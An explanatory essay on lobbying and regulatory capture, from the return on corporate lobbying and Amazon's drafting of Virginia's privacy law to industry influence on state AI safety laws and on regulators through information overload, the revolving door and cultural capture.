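The most quoted figure for the return on lobbying comes from a tax break in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. American companies then owed up to 35 percent tax on foreign profits, but only once they brought the money home, so many left it abroad. The Act temporarily let them bring profits home and pay at most 5.25 percent. Companies brought back $312 billion during this tax holiday, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby* (2009).

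Tax returns are confidential, so researchers can rarely see what a company gains from a new tax law. But companies that used the tax holiday had to disclose how much money they had brought home. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, by Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, used these disclosures to estimate how much tax the companies that lobbied for the holiday had saved, and divided the total by what they had spent on lobbying. The blogger mjperry (2009), in *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%*, puts the totals at $62 billion saved and $283 million spent, or about $220 for every dollar of lobbying. The drug maker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion.

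The return of $220 per dollar comes from a single campaign that succeeded, so a company that hires a lobbyist should not expect the same. If companies had run twenty campaigns at the same cost and the other nineteen had failed, the overall return would be $11 per dollar. Mazza said that nobody knew whether the figure was typical, and a radio report by WFIT (2012) adds that some companies probably lose money on lobbying.

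The tax holiday was open to companies that hadn't lobbied for it, and Eli Lilly was one of more than fifty companies in a coalition that had, so Lilly's lobbying didn't secure its tax cut by itself. If the $8.52 million Lilly spent on lobbying raised the chance that Congress would pass the holiday by one percentage point, its expected gain was $20 million, or a little over $2 for each dollar spent.

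The companies were also lucky in their timing. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, write that the European Union began imposing tariffs in March 2004 because of an illegal American export subsidy. Repealing the subsidy would bring the Treasury about $50 billion, and with an election coming, Congress was looking for ways to return the money to business. Before that, such a tax holiday had little chance of passing. The $62 billion figure also holds only if the companies would otherwise have brought the same money home and paid the full rate, but many would have left it abroad.

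Chen and colleagues tried to estimate what an extra dollar of lobbying brought in. They measured how much each company's political spending rose between 2001–02 and 2003–04. Companies with more to gain would lobby more, so the researchers used the conservatism of each company's closest ally in Congress, which might affect lobbying but not how much money the company had abroad. They reasoned that a conservative ally would need less persuading to cut taxes. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million of tax saved, about a seventh of the earlier ratio.

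The method was designed to give an upper bound. Even $32 is hard to interpret, because every company got the same low rate and it isn't clear how one company's extra lobbying could have increased its own saving.

### So little money

If an extra dollar of lobbying reliably returned even $32, companies would keep spending until the return fell. In 1972 Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in politics. American campaigns then cost about $200 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulatory costs were supposedly at stake.

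*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found much the same mismatch in 2000, when candidates and parties raised nearly $3 billion and the federal government spent $2 trillion. One estimate it draws on would mean that $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry in 1985 bought more than $5 billion in benefits over five years. Yet 40 percent of Fortune 500 companies had no political action committee (PAC), and only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit of $10,000.

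"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" argues that most campaign contributions are more like gifts to charity than investments. Individuals gave about four fifths of the money in 2000, roughly $115 each, because they cared about politics or a friend had asked. Top executives at twelve large corporations gave about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the share of national income that went to campaigns. Since politicians can raise money from 21 million people, a single company's contribution gives it little influence over them.

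They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC money and votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support. Their own analysis used the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members for voting its way between 1978 and 1994. When they followed the same members over time, changes in the contributions a member received had no detectable effect on that member's score.

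This doesn't contradict McKay, because microlegislation is hard to detect in recorded votes. A senator's party and voters care how she votes on a health bill, but very few of them will ask about one phrase in one of 564 amendments. The evidence on votes isn't settled either. *Vote Buying in the US Congress*, a study of two decades of House votes, links well-timed contributions with bills that passed narrowly.

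Ansolabehere and colleagues wrote before 2010, when the Supreme Court let companies spend without limit on independent election advertising. Interest groups had also always spent less on contributions than on lobbying. In 1997 and 1998 they spent about $3 billion on lobbying, ten times what they gave through PACs.

An extra dollar probably buys far less than the average dollar appears to, which would partly answer Tullock. A company may need very little money if it has a willing senator and a bill that is about to pass, but without them it can spend a great deal and get nothing.

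### What PwC learned in confidence

A firm can also profit from seeing a tax law early. In the mid-2010s the Australian Treasury consulted outside experts on new rules to stop multinationals from avoiding tax by booking their Australian sales abroad. One of the experts, Peter Collins, a tax partner at the accounting firm PwC Australia, signed confidentiality agreements but told colleagues what he had learned. PwC used the information to sell multinational clients ways to restructure their business so that the rules would not apply to them. The firm began approaching companies before the first of the rules took effect in January 2016. The tax office noticed the new structures that year and issued public warnings about them.

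The source of PwC's knowledge took much longer to become public. In late 2022 the Tax Practitioners Board, which registers Australian tax advisers, barred Collins for two years and found that PwC had failed to manage its conflicts of interest. In May 2023 a Senate committee published 144 pages of internal emails, which showed that the information had spread far beyond one partner. PwC's chief executive stepped down, the Treasury referred the matter to the federal police, and the firm sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

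PwC's misconduct was in how it used the Treasury's plans, and the findings against the firm do not establish that Collins skewed the wording of the rules. A search for copied text would therefore have found nothing. The Treasury had a good reason to consult someone like him, because it needed people who knew how multinationals avoid tax, and many of those people work for the firms that help multinationals do it.

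## Technology and AI companies as authors of state law

Amazon wrote the first draft of Virginia's 2021 consumer privacy law. The bill's sponsor, state senator Dave Marsden, said in an interview for The Markup's *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation* that the draft came from an Amazon lobbyist. Legislators seldom admit such things, so the case is unusually clear.

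### Amazon's bill in Virginia

Marsden also confirmed Amazon's authorship to Reuters, whose reporters had reviewed hundreds of the company's internal documents for *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021). He said he got the text from Meade Spotts, a Richmond lobbyist working for Amazon. The company came to him because he had already helped pass another bill it had drafted ("You stick with the horse that's working with you, I guess," he said). That bill let small delivery robots carry packages from trucks to people's homes.

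Amazon had been cultivating Marsden for years. In a programme called "watering the flowers", its staff ranked officials by importance and logged every contact with them in a database. A 2014 document marks Marsden as a priority. Amazon also raised its political donations in Virginia from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. But Marsden was already friendly to business, and his explanation sounds more like Hall and Deardorff's legislative subsidy than a bought vote. "There wasn't anybody else trying to write anything," he told The Markup. Leonard Bennett, a Virginia lawyer who advises a consumer group, said nobody had consulted consumer advocates and that they heard of the bill only shortly before it passed.

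For technical questions, Amazon referred Marsden to Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that Amazon and other technology companies help fund. Marsden says Amazon told him about the funding. Gray says that her group is independent and that Amazon is one of more than 200 donors. She later joined a ten-member committee on how to carry out the law, along with two people who worked or had recently worked for technology trade groups. The committee had no members from consumer or privacy groups.

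The law lets companies track people for targeted advertising and sell their data until they opt out. It let companies build marketing profiles from people's internet searches and analyse some smart-speaker recordings without consent. Customers can't sue, so only Virginia's attorney general can enforce the law, and that office has many other cases to pursue. Suppose a company illegally sold the location data of a million people. If each could claim $100, one group lawsuit would put $100 million at risk, and a private lawyer would readily bring it.

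Amazon did not comment on who drafted the bill. It said the law gave businesses certainty while protecting consumers, and that state officials were the right people to handle complaints. It also called the premise of Reuters' article flawed because the reporters had relied partly on early, incomplete drafts of documents. That objection doesn't affect the finding about who drafted the bill, because Marsden confirmed it himself.

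Amazon worked from an existing bill. The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* traces the Virginia law to the Washington Privacy Act, first introduced in 2019 in the home state of Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies testified in favour of the Washington bill, and Protocol, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft had also contributed to the Virginia draft. The Washington bill passed the state Senate by 48 to 1 in March 2021, but local privacy groups fought it and it failed year after year. A very similar bill quickly became law in Virginia, where few people were paying attention.

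The best documentary evidence of companies supplying the wording of a state law also comes from Washington, which passed a law in 2017 on biometric data, such as fingerprints and voice recordings. Reuters obtained emails showing that lobbyists for Amazon and other companies had persuaded legislators to insert alternative language, often verbatim. The bill's author called the law the first of its kind. Amazon said in an internal update that the law would have "little, if any" direct effect on its practices.

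### How the template spread

After Virginia passed its privacy law, trade groups urged other states to copy it. The Internet Association asked Minnesota to "mirror" the law, and the State Privacy and Security Coalition asked Hawaii to drop a bill that differed too much from it. The Markup counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for five large technology companies and two trade groups in the 31 states that considered privacy bills. That is about 14 per state, although some may have been working on other subjects.

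Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored Utah's bill, said that a lawyer for technology companies had sent him suggested language and that he "introduced the bill as that". He would not name the lawyer. A lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition helped him present a revised version, which became law in 2022.

In 2020, Connecticut Senator Bob Duff introduced a bill that would have let people sue, and he recalled a hearing room full of "every single lobbyist I've ever known in Hartford". That bill and his next one failed. Another senator told The Markup that the bill that then moved forward began with the legislature's own drafting office putting the wording of Virginia's law into Connecticut's terminology.

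In 2021 The Markup found that 14 of 20 proposed state bills used Virginia's framework or a weaker one. It put a bill in this group if people had to opt out of tracking and could not sue, or if the bill did not address those points. Two bills can meet these criteria without sharing any text. The sponsors in Illinois and Kentucky said they had not consulted the industry and had instead looked at what other states were doing. Once one state has enacted a company's draft, legislators elsewhere may copy it in good faith as an ordinary statute.

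Stricter bills failed in North Dakota and Oklahoma. North Dakota's would have required companies to get consent first and would have let people sue. It lost 75 to 19 after a hearing at which only companies and trade groups testified, all of them against it. In Oklahoma, Representative Collin Walke replaced a similar bill with one he called "Virginia-esque", but some companies still objected, and it also died.

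The claim of capture is therefore stronger for the states as a group than for Virginia alone. Marsden can argue that even a weak law moved policy towards the public interest, because Virginians had no general privacy law before his and no stronger bill was waiting. In Connecticut and Oklahoma, industry lobbying helped to defeat a stronger bill. The pattern also repeated across states, as Carpenter and Moss require. Critics would still have to show that the stricter rules were better for the public despite their costs, which trade groups said would include ruinous lawsuits over honest mistakes.

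By the end of 2024 about twenty states had general privacy laws, most of them closer to Virginia's than to California's. Maryland departed from the Virginia template that year with a law that bans the sale of sensitive data and limits companies to collecting what they need to provide the product a customer has asked for. Like Virginia's law, it leaves enforcement to the attorney general. California, which never adopted the template, lets residents set their browsers to refuse the sale of their data on every website at once, and lets them sue over some security failures. It tightened its rules again in 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Data brokers will have to process deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45, and people can ask a business to delete information it obtained about them from others.

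### SB 53 and the rewriting of the RAISE Act

State laws on the most powerful AI models have also spread by copying, but there is much less evidence that companies wrote the original.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill. He objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering where people would use it. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53. It covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

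An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, notes that this requirement was removed, as were similar ones in three other California AI bills. It doesn't say who had them removed, but as a possible explanation it quotes a letter from the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, who argued that AI auditing had no agreed standards and hardly any qualified auditors. OpenAI says it worked with legislators in California and New York on their safety laws, but that doesn't show whether it wrote any of the text.

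New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its entire text with SB 53's, almost word for word. Two people who had seen her edits described them to Lapowsky (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*).

| Subject | RAISE Act as the legislature passed it | Hochul's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train models | Those with revenue above $500 million |
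| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Once there is evidence of increased risk | Only after harm has occurred |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million |
| Small models trained on the output of large ones | Covered | Not covered |

The text was already California law, so no company had to draft it. The proposal went further than New York's technology trade group, Tech:NYC, had sought. According to Lapowsky's sources, the group had told negotiators it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's.

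Companies and investors could also apply pressure through political spending. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just released an advertisement against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress. One source's "gut reaction" was that the committee had scared Hochul. That is a guess, and there was also money on Bores's side, since he had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson said that donations do not affect her decisions.

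Hochul signed a compromise later that month that kept most of California's structure, including the revenue threshold. The legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (California allows 15 days) and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. They also got a new office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, but they did not recover the ban on releasing dangerous models.

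### Two bills in Illinois

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, under which an AI developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

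The shield mattered because companies are usually liable for carelessness, and they are liable even without fault for some dangerous activities. Suppose a developer faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of carelessly causing $50 billion in damage. Its expected cost is $50 million a year, which gives it a reason to spend money on preventing the accident. Under SB 3444, the victims would have borne that cost, and the developer would have had much less reason to prevent the accident.

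Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic's head of state government relations called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, said the bill offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

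A month later OpenAI disavowed the liability shield. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told the state Senate that the company had backed SB 3444 because it would help align state and national rules. She said OpenAI had been silent on the shield and that some people had taken its silence for endorsement, according to a Transformer article quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Her account is a little hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's central provision and the company had publicly praised the bill's approach. But a company can support a bill for one feature and leave the sponsor to negotiate the rest.

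No public evidence so far shows that OpenAI or any other AI company wrote SB 3444. The legislature's record lists Cunningham as the sponsor and does not identify a drafter, which is normal. The bill's protection for developers might raise suspicion that a company wrote it, but a legislator who wanted to attract AI businesses could have written the same clause.

Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315. It follows the California and New York laws but adds the annual independent audits that both states had dropped. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each hired lobbyists in the state capital and joined private talks on the Senate's AI bills. The sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, first backed a version that also required companies to protect children from chatbot harms. She said she changed course because of "recommendations and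 red lines" raised in the negotiations. She did not say whose red lines they were, and Anthropic had supported the stricter version.

Along with the companies, Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI helped shape SB 315, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet, a trade group, objected that auditors would make subjective judgements without national standards. The House passed the bill unanimously, only five senators voted against it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Wisor called it a huge step forward but pointed out that the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan, so a company could pass the audit and still release a risky model.

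### California's audit laws

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on it from auditing a company's compliance with state AI law. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with particular expertise in AI risk as independent verification organizations, a higher credential. Neither law requires AI companies to be audited.

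California's official bill analyses can name the outside group behind a bill, which Congress does not require. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* names Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, as the bill's source. Like ALEC with its model AI bills, Fathom wanted several states to adopt the idea. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom expected similar bills in two more states soon. By June 2026, two members of Congress had included the kind of organisation SB 813 proposed in a draft federal bill.

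Fathom's original plan would have given a certified developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage unless it had committed intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. It also replaces a proposed expert commission, which the Chamber of Commerce had criticised, with an existing agency. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

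OpenAI announced its support for both laws on the day Newsom signed them, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Nine days later Newsom ordered the state to put the laws into effect sooner. He also asked for expert advice by November 16 on placing auditors inside AI companies and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

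### How much the companies wrote

The table grades the evidence in each case, from a company that drafted the bill to one that merely backed it.

| Law or bill | Best evidence of industry's part | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia privacy law (2021) | The sponsor named Amazon as the author | Drafted |
| Utah privacy law (2022) | The sponsor introduced text from an unnamed lawyer for technology companies | Drafted |
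| Washington biometrics law (2017) | Emails show legislators accepting lobbyists' words | Proposed wording |
| SB 53, California | OpenAI says it worked with legislators | Negotiated |
| RAISE Act, New York | Tech:NYC gave its views on competing texts | Negotiated |
| SB 315, Illinois | OpenAI and Anthropic took part in private talks | Negotiated |
| SB 3444, Illinois | OpenAI testified in support | Merely backed |
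| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | OpenAI announced its support | Merely backed |

The AI laws rank lower than the privacy laws, perhaps partly because they are newer. Reporters learned about Virginia and Washington from a sponsor who spoke freely and from emails released under public-records laws. Nobody has yet published anything comparable for the AI bills, and their grades could rise if more evidence comes out.

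### Why companies support rules for themselves

Under Stigler's theory, established companies may welcome regulation because it keeps newcomers out. This is one possible explanation of why OpenAI and Anthropic support laws that bind them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear and of harming start-ups.

The $500 million revenue threshold counts against the explanation that large companies wanted to burden newcomers. A start-up with a powerful model and few customers escapes the heaviest duties in all three states. Large companies that wanted to burden newcomers would have had reason to prefer the RAISE Act's original test of $100 million in computing spending, which a new developer reaches well before it earns $500 million. But industry groups fought the RAISE Act, and the final version spares these start-ups.

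Under SB 315, a smaller developer still has some duties once it trains a model above the computing threshold, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that analysts expect about 30 models to pass that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The duties that begin at $500 million in revenue are also a heavier burden for a company that has just reached that level. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 1 percent of that company's revenue, but only 0.025 percent for a company earning $20 billion. Still, $5 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, which keeps out far more competitors than these laws could.

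Stigler's theory fits AB 1405's rules for auditors better than it fits SB 3444's liability shield. AB 1405 is an occupational licence of the kind he studied, and it favours one established profession, since licensed accountants automatically meet some of its requirements. The liability shield would have worked like a subsidy that newcomers could share.

The other explanation is that companies expect regulation anyway and want it to be mild and uniform. For privacy law, a 2018 Amazon document gives direct evidence. It says "we strongly prefer no regulation", but adds that if rules became inevitable, the company would try to narrow them as much as possible. Ashkan Soltani, who helped write California's privacy law, thought the industry was also getting weak state laws passed to show Congress that weaker options existed. In AI, OpenAI has repeatedly said that it wants national rules, and that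 matching state laws could serve as a substitute until Congress acts.

This second explanation accounts for most of the record, but not all of it. Both companies accepted audits in Illinois that California and New York had dropped. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in June 2026 by proposing that the government block the release of models that fail safety tests. His proposal would apply above a computing threshold, so it could burden newcomers more than the state laws do. But someone who sincerely believed in the dangers would also propose it, so we can't infer a company's motive from its support for a rule.

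Anthropic opposed SB 3444, even though the bill would have protected it from lawsuits as much as OpenAI. This is some evidence that Anthropic wants more than protection for itself, but the two companies were feuding in public at the time, and opposing the bill also embarrassed a rival.

Opponents of regulation have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, backed both Leading the Future and a group that spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he in turn accused many federal politicians of being "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of rules. If he is right, that would be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 while its president was funding a committee that attacks state AI laws.

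Neither accusation meets Carpenter and Moss's test. SB 315's main duties do not begin until January 2028, so it is too early to measure whether the law protects the public or keeps anyone out of the market.

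## Influence over regulators through information, jobs and shared outlook

Once a law like Illinois's SB 315 takes effect, officials have to interpret it and decide whom to investigate. A company can influence those officials even if it wrote none of the law. It can overwhelm them with information, hold out the prospect of a job, or lead them to adopt its outlook. Researchers call these channels information capture, the revolving door and cultural capture. The names are a little misleading, because none of the three alone is enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

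### Too much to read

The main account of information capture is law professor Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She traces the problem to well-meant reforms of the 1970s, when campaigners such as Ralph Nader wanted to open up the agencies. Congress gave the public access to agency records and made agencies listen to anyone a rule might affect. But neither Congress nor the courts limited how much anyone could send, which Wagner calls "filter failure". An appeal court may restrict the pages, margins and even font size of a lawyer's brief, whereas a trade association can file 9,000 pages in a rulemaking and the agency must consider them all. The association pays nothing for the time that officials and other groups spend reading them.

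Suppose an agency proposes to restrict a chemical in food packaging, and a health charity has $40,000 to spend on the rule. Its scientist costs $100 an hour and reads ten technical pages in that time. If the manufacturers file 300 pages, the charity can have them all checked for $3,000 and spend the rest on a reply. If they file 9,000 pages, the reading alone would cost $90,000, so the charity gives up without the manufacturers having to persuade anybody.

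From then on, the officials have nobody to tell them which of the manufacturers' points are trivial or wrong. They are short of time, and most of the evidence and threats to sue come from the manufacturers. Wagner expects this to change some of the officials' choices, though she doesn't expect them to give in on everything. Some officials may even be relieved to let the industry write the rule, since that gets it finished sooner.

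Olson explained why the public struggles to organise. Wagner adds that rising costs can drive out even a group that has organised. Complexity also makes it harder for the group to raise money, because a dispute over one table in an exposure model is hard to explain to donors.

Information capture can defeat even officials who are determined to resist it, whereas job offers work only on officials who want the jobs. Wagner thinks information capture can happen without anyone planning it, since every participant has a reason to send too much information rather than too little. Such a case would fail the third step of Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires intent. Wagner draws mainly on pollution rules, which are unusually technical, so her theory probably fits simpler rules less well.

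### What comments change

Wagner explains how companies could dominate the rulemaking record. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) tested whether rules then change in companies' favor. They compared almost 1,700 comments on 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with the content of the final rules. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that they had more influence where they made up a larger share of the commenters.

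Business sent more than 57 percent of those comments and public interest groups sent 6 percent, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. That is about 32 comments from business on the average rule, and three or four from public interest groups. With so few comments from public interest groups, the study could easily have missed whatever influence they had. The result for business is firmer, but it doesn't show why agencies listened. Companies often know best what a rule would cost and which parts of it won't work, and when an agency corrects a real mistake they point out, that isn't capture.

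Companies can also get what they want before anyone comments on a proposed rule. In *Ex Parte* (2014), Susan Webb Yackee argues that interest groups often shape a rule while officials are still drafting the proposal, and sometimes keep an issue off the agenda. A company that succeeds at that stage doesn't need to ask for changes later, so a study of comments would miss its influence.

Businesses can also try to influence rules while the White House reviews them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change during it when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Part of this difference may arise because companies lobby hardest on rules that the White House already doubts.

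More recent evidence suggests that agencies often respond to comments without changing their rules. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026). Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to create a record that will stand up in court.

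How often an agency cites companies is therefore a poor measure of their influence. Love's figure also needs careful interpretation, because some commenters want no change. If charities ask an agency to strengthen a weak proposed rule and manufacturers ask it to leave the text alone, the manufacturers win if the text stays the same.

### Who supplies the evidence on AI

AI seems prone to information capture. Dickinson points out that policymakers who know they don't understand a technology turn to people who do, and that these people often work for the dominant companies. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators in which respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

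Tran and colleagues therefore examined what commenters sent. They started with the 13,698 comments in 40 dockets on AI from ten federal agencies. (A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information.) They removed comments under two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with copies from mass campaigns and unusable files, which left 2,664. They used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited, then estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite at the same length. The last column applies their ratios to a comment of typical length.

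| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, with 83 percent fewer citations to research articles. Universities cited research at about eight times the rate businesses did. After adjusting for length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups all cited significantly more research than businesses. These results count against the simple account that AI companies overwhelm agencies with technical literature nobody else can match.

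But Wagner's theory is about total volume, and the researchers controlled for length, which is one of the main things a rich company can buy. In their model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a company that wrote twice as much as a university would cite about as many sources. They also left out reports attached to comments, which a company trying to overwhelm an agency would probably use. Wagner's list of tactics also includes phone calls, meetings and lawsuits, which a study of written comments can't measure.

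Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited government sources at 2.3 times the business rate and legal sources at 3.3 times. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms leave it to their associations to cite such sources. If so, the business rate understates how much evidence the industry as a whole supplied.

A count of citations can't show whether the evidence was balanced. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" because they drew on many kinds of source, but a campaigner can easily cite many sources that all support one position. Of all the citations that commenters made to their own organisations' work, more than half came from just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. The researchers couldn't test whether any of this evidence affected a rule, because many of the dockets have not led to one.

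### Jobs on the other side

The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and the industries it oversees. Citigroup, whose lobbyists drafted the swaps amendment, has benefited from it more than most. The Center for American Progress repeats Senator Warren's observation that three of four successive Treasury secretaries under Democratic presidents had ties to the bank before or after their time in government, and that the fourth turned down a top job there.

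A company that hires a former official may be paying for her knowledge of the rules or for her access to former colleagues. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated the two by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses a contact but keeps her knowledge of tax or farm policy. The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 percent on average after the senator left, or about $182,000 a year, which suggests that clients had been paying at least partly for the contact. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it also followed departures that nobody had expected.

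Clients were clearly paying for access, though the remaining 76 percent of revenue may reflect expertise, other contacts or both. The study can't show what the clients got for their money.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi examined whether lobbyists sell connections or expertise, using campaign donations to identify which politicians a lobbyist knew. Lobbyists tended to change subject when those politicians changed committees. If a senator moved from a health committee to a banking committee, for example, a connected lobbyist would tend to follow, whereas one who sold expertise in health should have kept lobbying about health. Lobbyists with expertise in an issue earned more than those without it, but being well connected brought a considerably larger premium.

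Both studies are about Congress. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) say scholars have neglected what former insiders contribute in agencies, where most policy decisions and lobbying take place. In an agency, the greater worry is often about officials who haven't left yet. In Laffont and Tirole's model, companies reward officials' silence with later jobs, and a government lawyer might well go easy on a law firm's clients because she hopes to work for the firm.

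She could also impress the firm by beating it in court. Ed deHaan and colleagues tested both possibilities in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Overall, the prospect of private work seemed to make the lawyers more aggressive, but the study found some signs of leniency in Washington.

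David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found a similar pattern among bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks hired them as a reward for leniency, few should have left at those times. The researchers argue that strict or complicated rules raise the value of people who understand them. But an official who plans to sell her knowledge would then gain from making the rules harder to follow.

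Patent examiners behave more as Laffont and Tirole would expect. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other likely employers. The resulting patents tended to be of lower quality, judging by how often others cited them.

The difference may depend on what a future employer can see. A government trial lawyer can show her skill by winning cases, but a patent examiner has few ways to impress a firm other than granting its patents. If that is right, a rule that delays all moves from government to industry would weaken the lawyer's motive to be strict and the examiner's motive to be lenient.

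### Thinking like the industry

An official with plenty of time and no interest in an industry job may still favour the industry because she has come to share its outlook. The law professor James Kwak called this cultural capture in his chapter on the 2008 financial crisis in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Regulators often face questions on which the evidence is unclear, such as how much capital a bank needs to survive a crash unlike any before it. Kwak argues that in such cases they lean towards the views of people they identify with, look up to or know.

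Suppose a supervisor must decide whether to accept a bank's new model of its own risks. She studied economics at the same university as the bank's analysts and uses the same jargon. They are clever and earn five times what she does. She sees one of them every Saturday at her daughter's football practice. The only person to question the model is a consumer advocate she has never met, who gets some of the terms wrong. The supervisor approves the model in good faith, and the bank holds less capital.

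Engstrom (2013) describes cultural capture as a "creeping colonization of ideas", and contrasts it with the classic theory built on unequal stakes.

Cultural capture is hard to identify because the supervisor might have approved the model because it was good. An official who has absorbed an industry's outlook makes the same decisions, and gives the same reasons, as one persuaded by the industry's sound arguments. Interviews won't distinguish the two, because both believe what they say. Counting their social ties won't either, since people who already agree tend to become friends and apply for similar jobs. Officials with friends at a bank are also more likely to end up working there, so it's hard to separate cultural capture from the revolving door.

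Ideally, a researcher would study an agency that assigned its staff to companies at random, though agencies have little reason to do this. She could check whether officials who spent longest with a company came to share its views on questions where the evidence hadn't changed.

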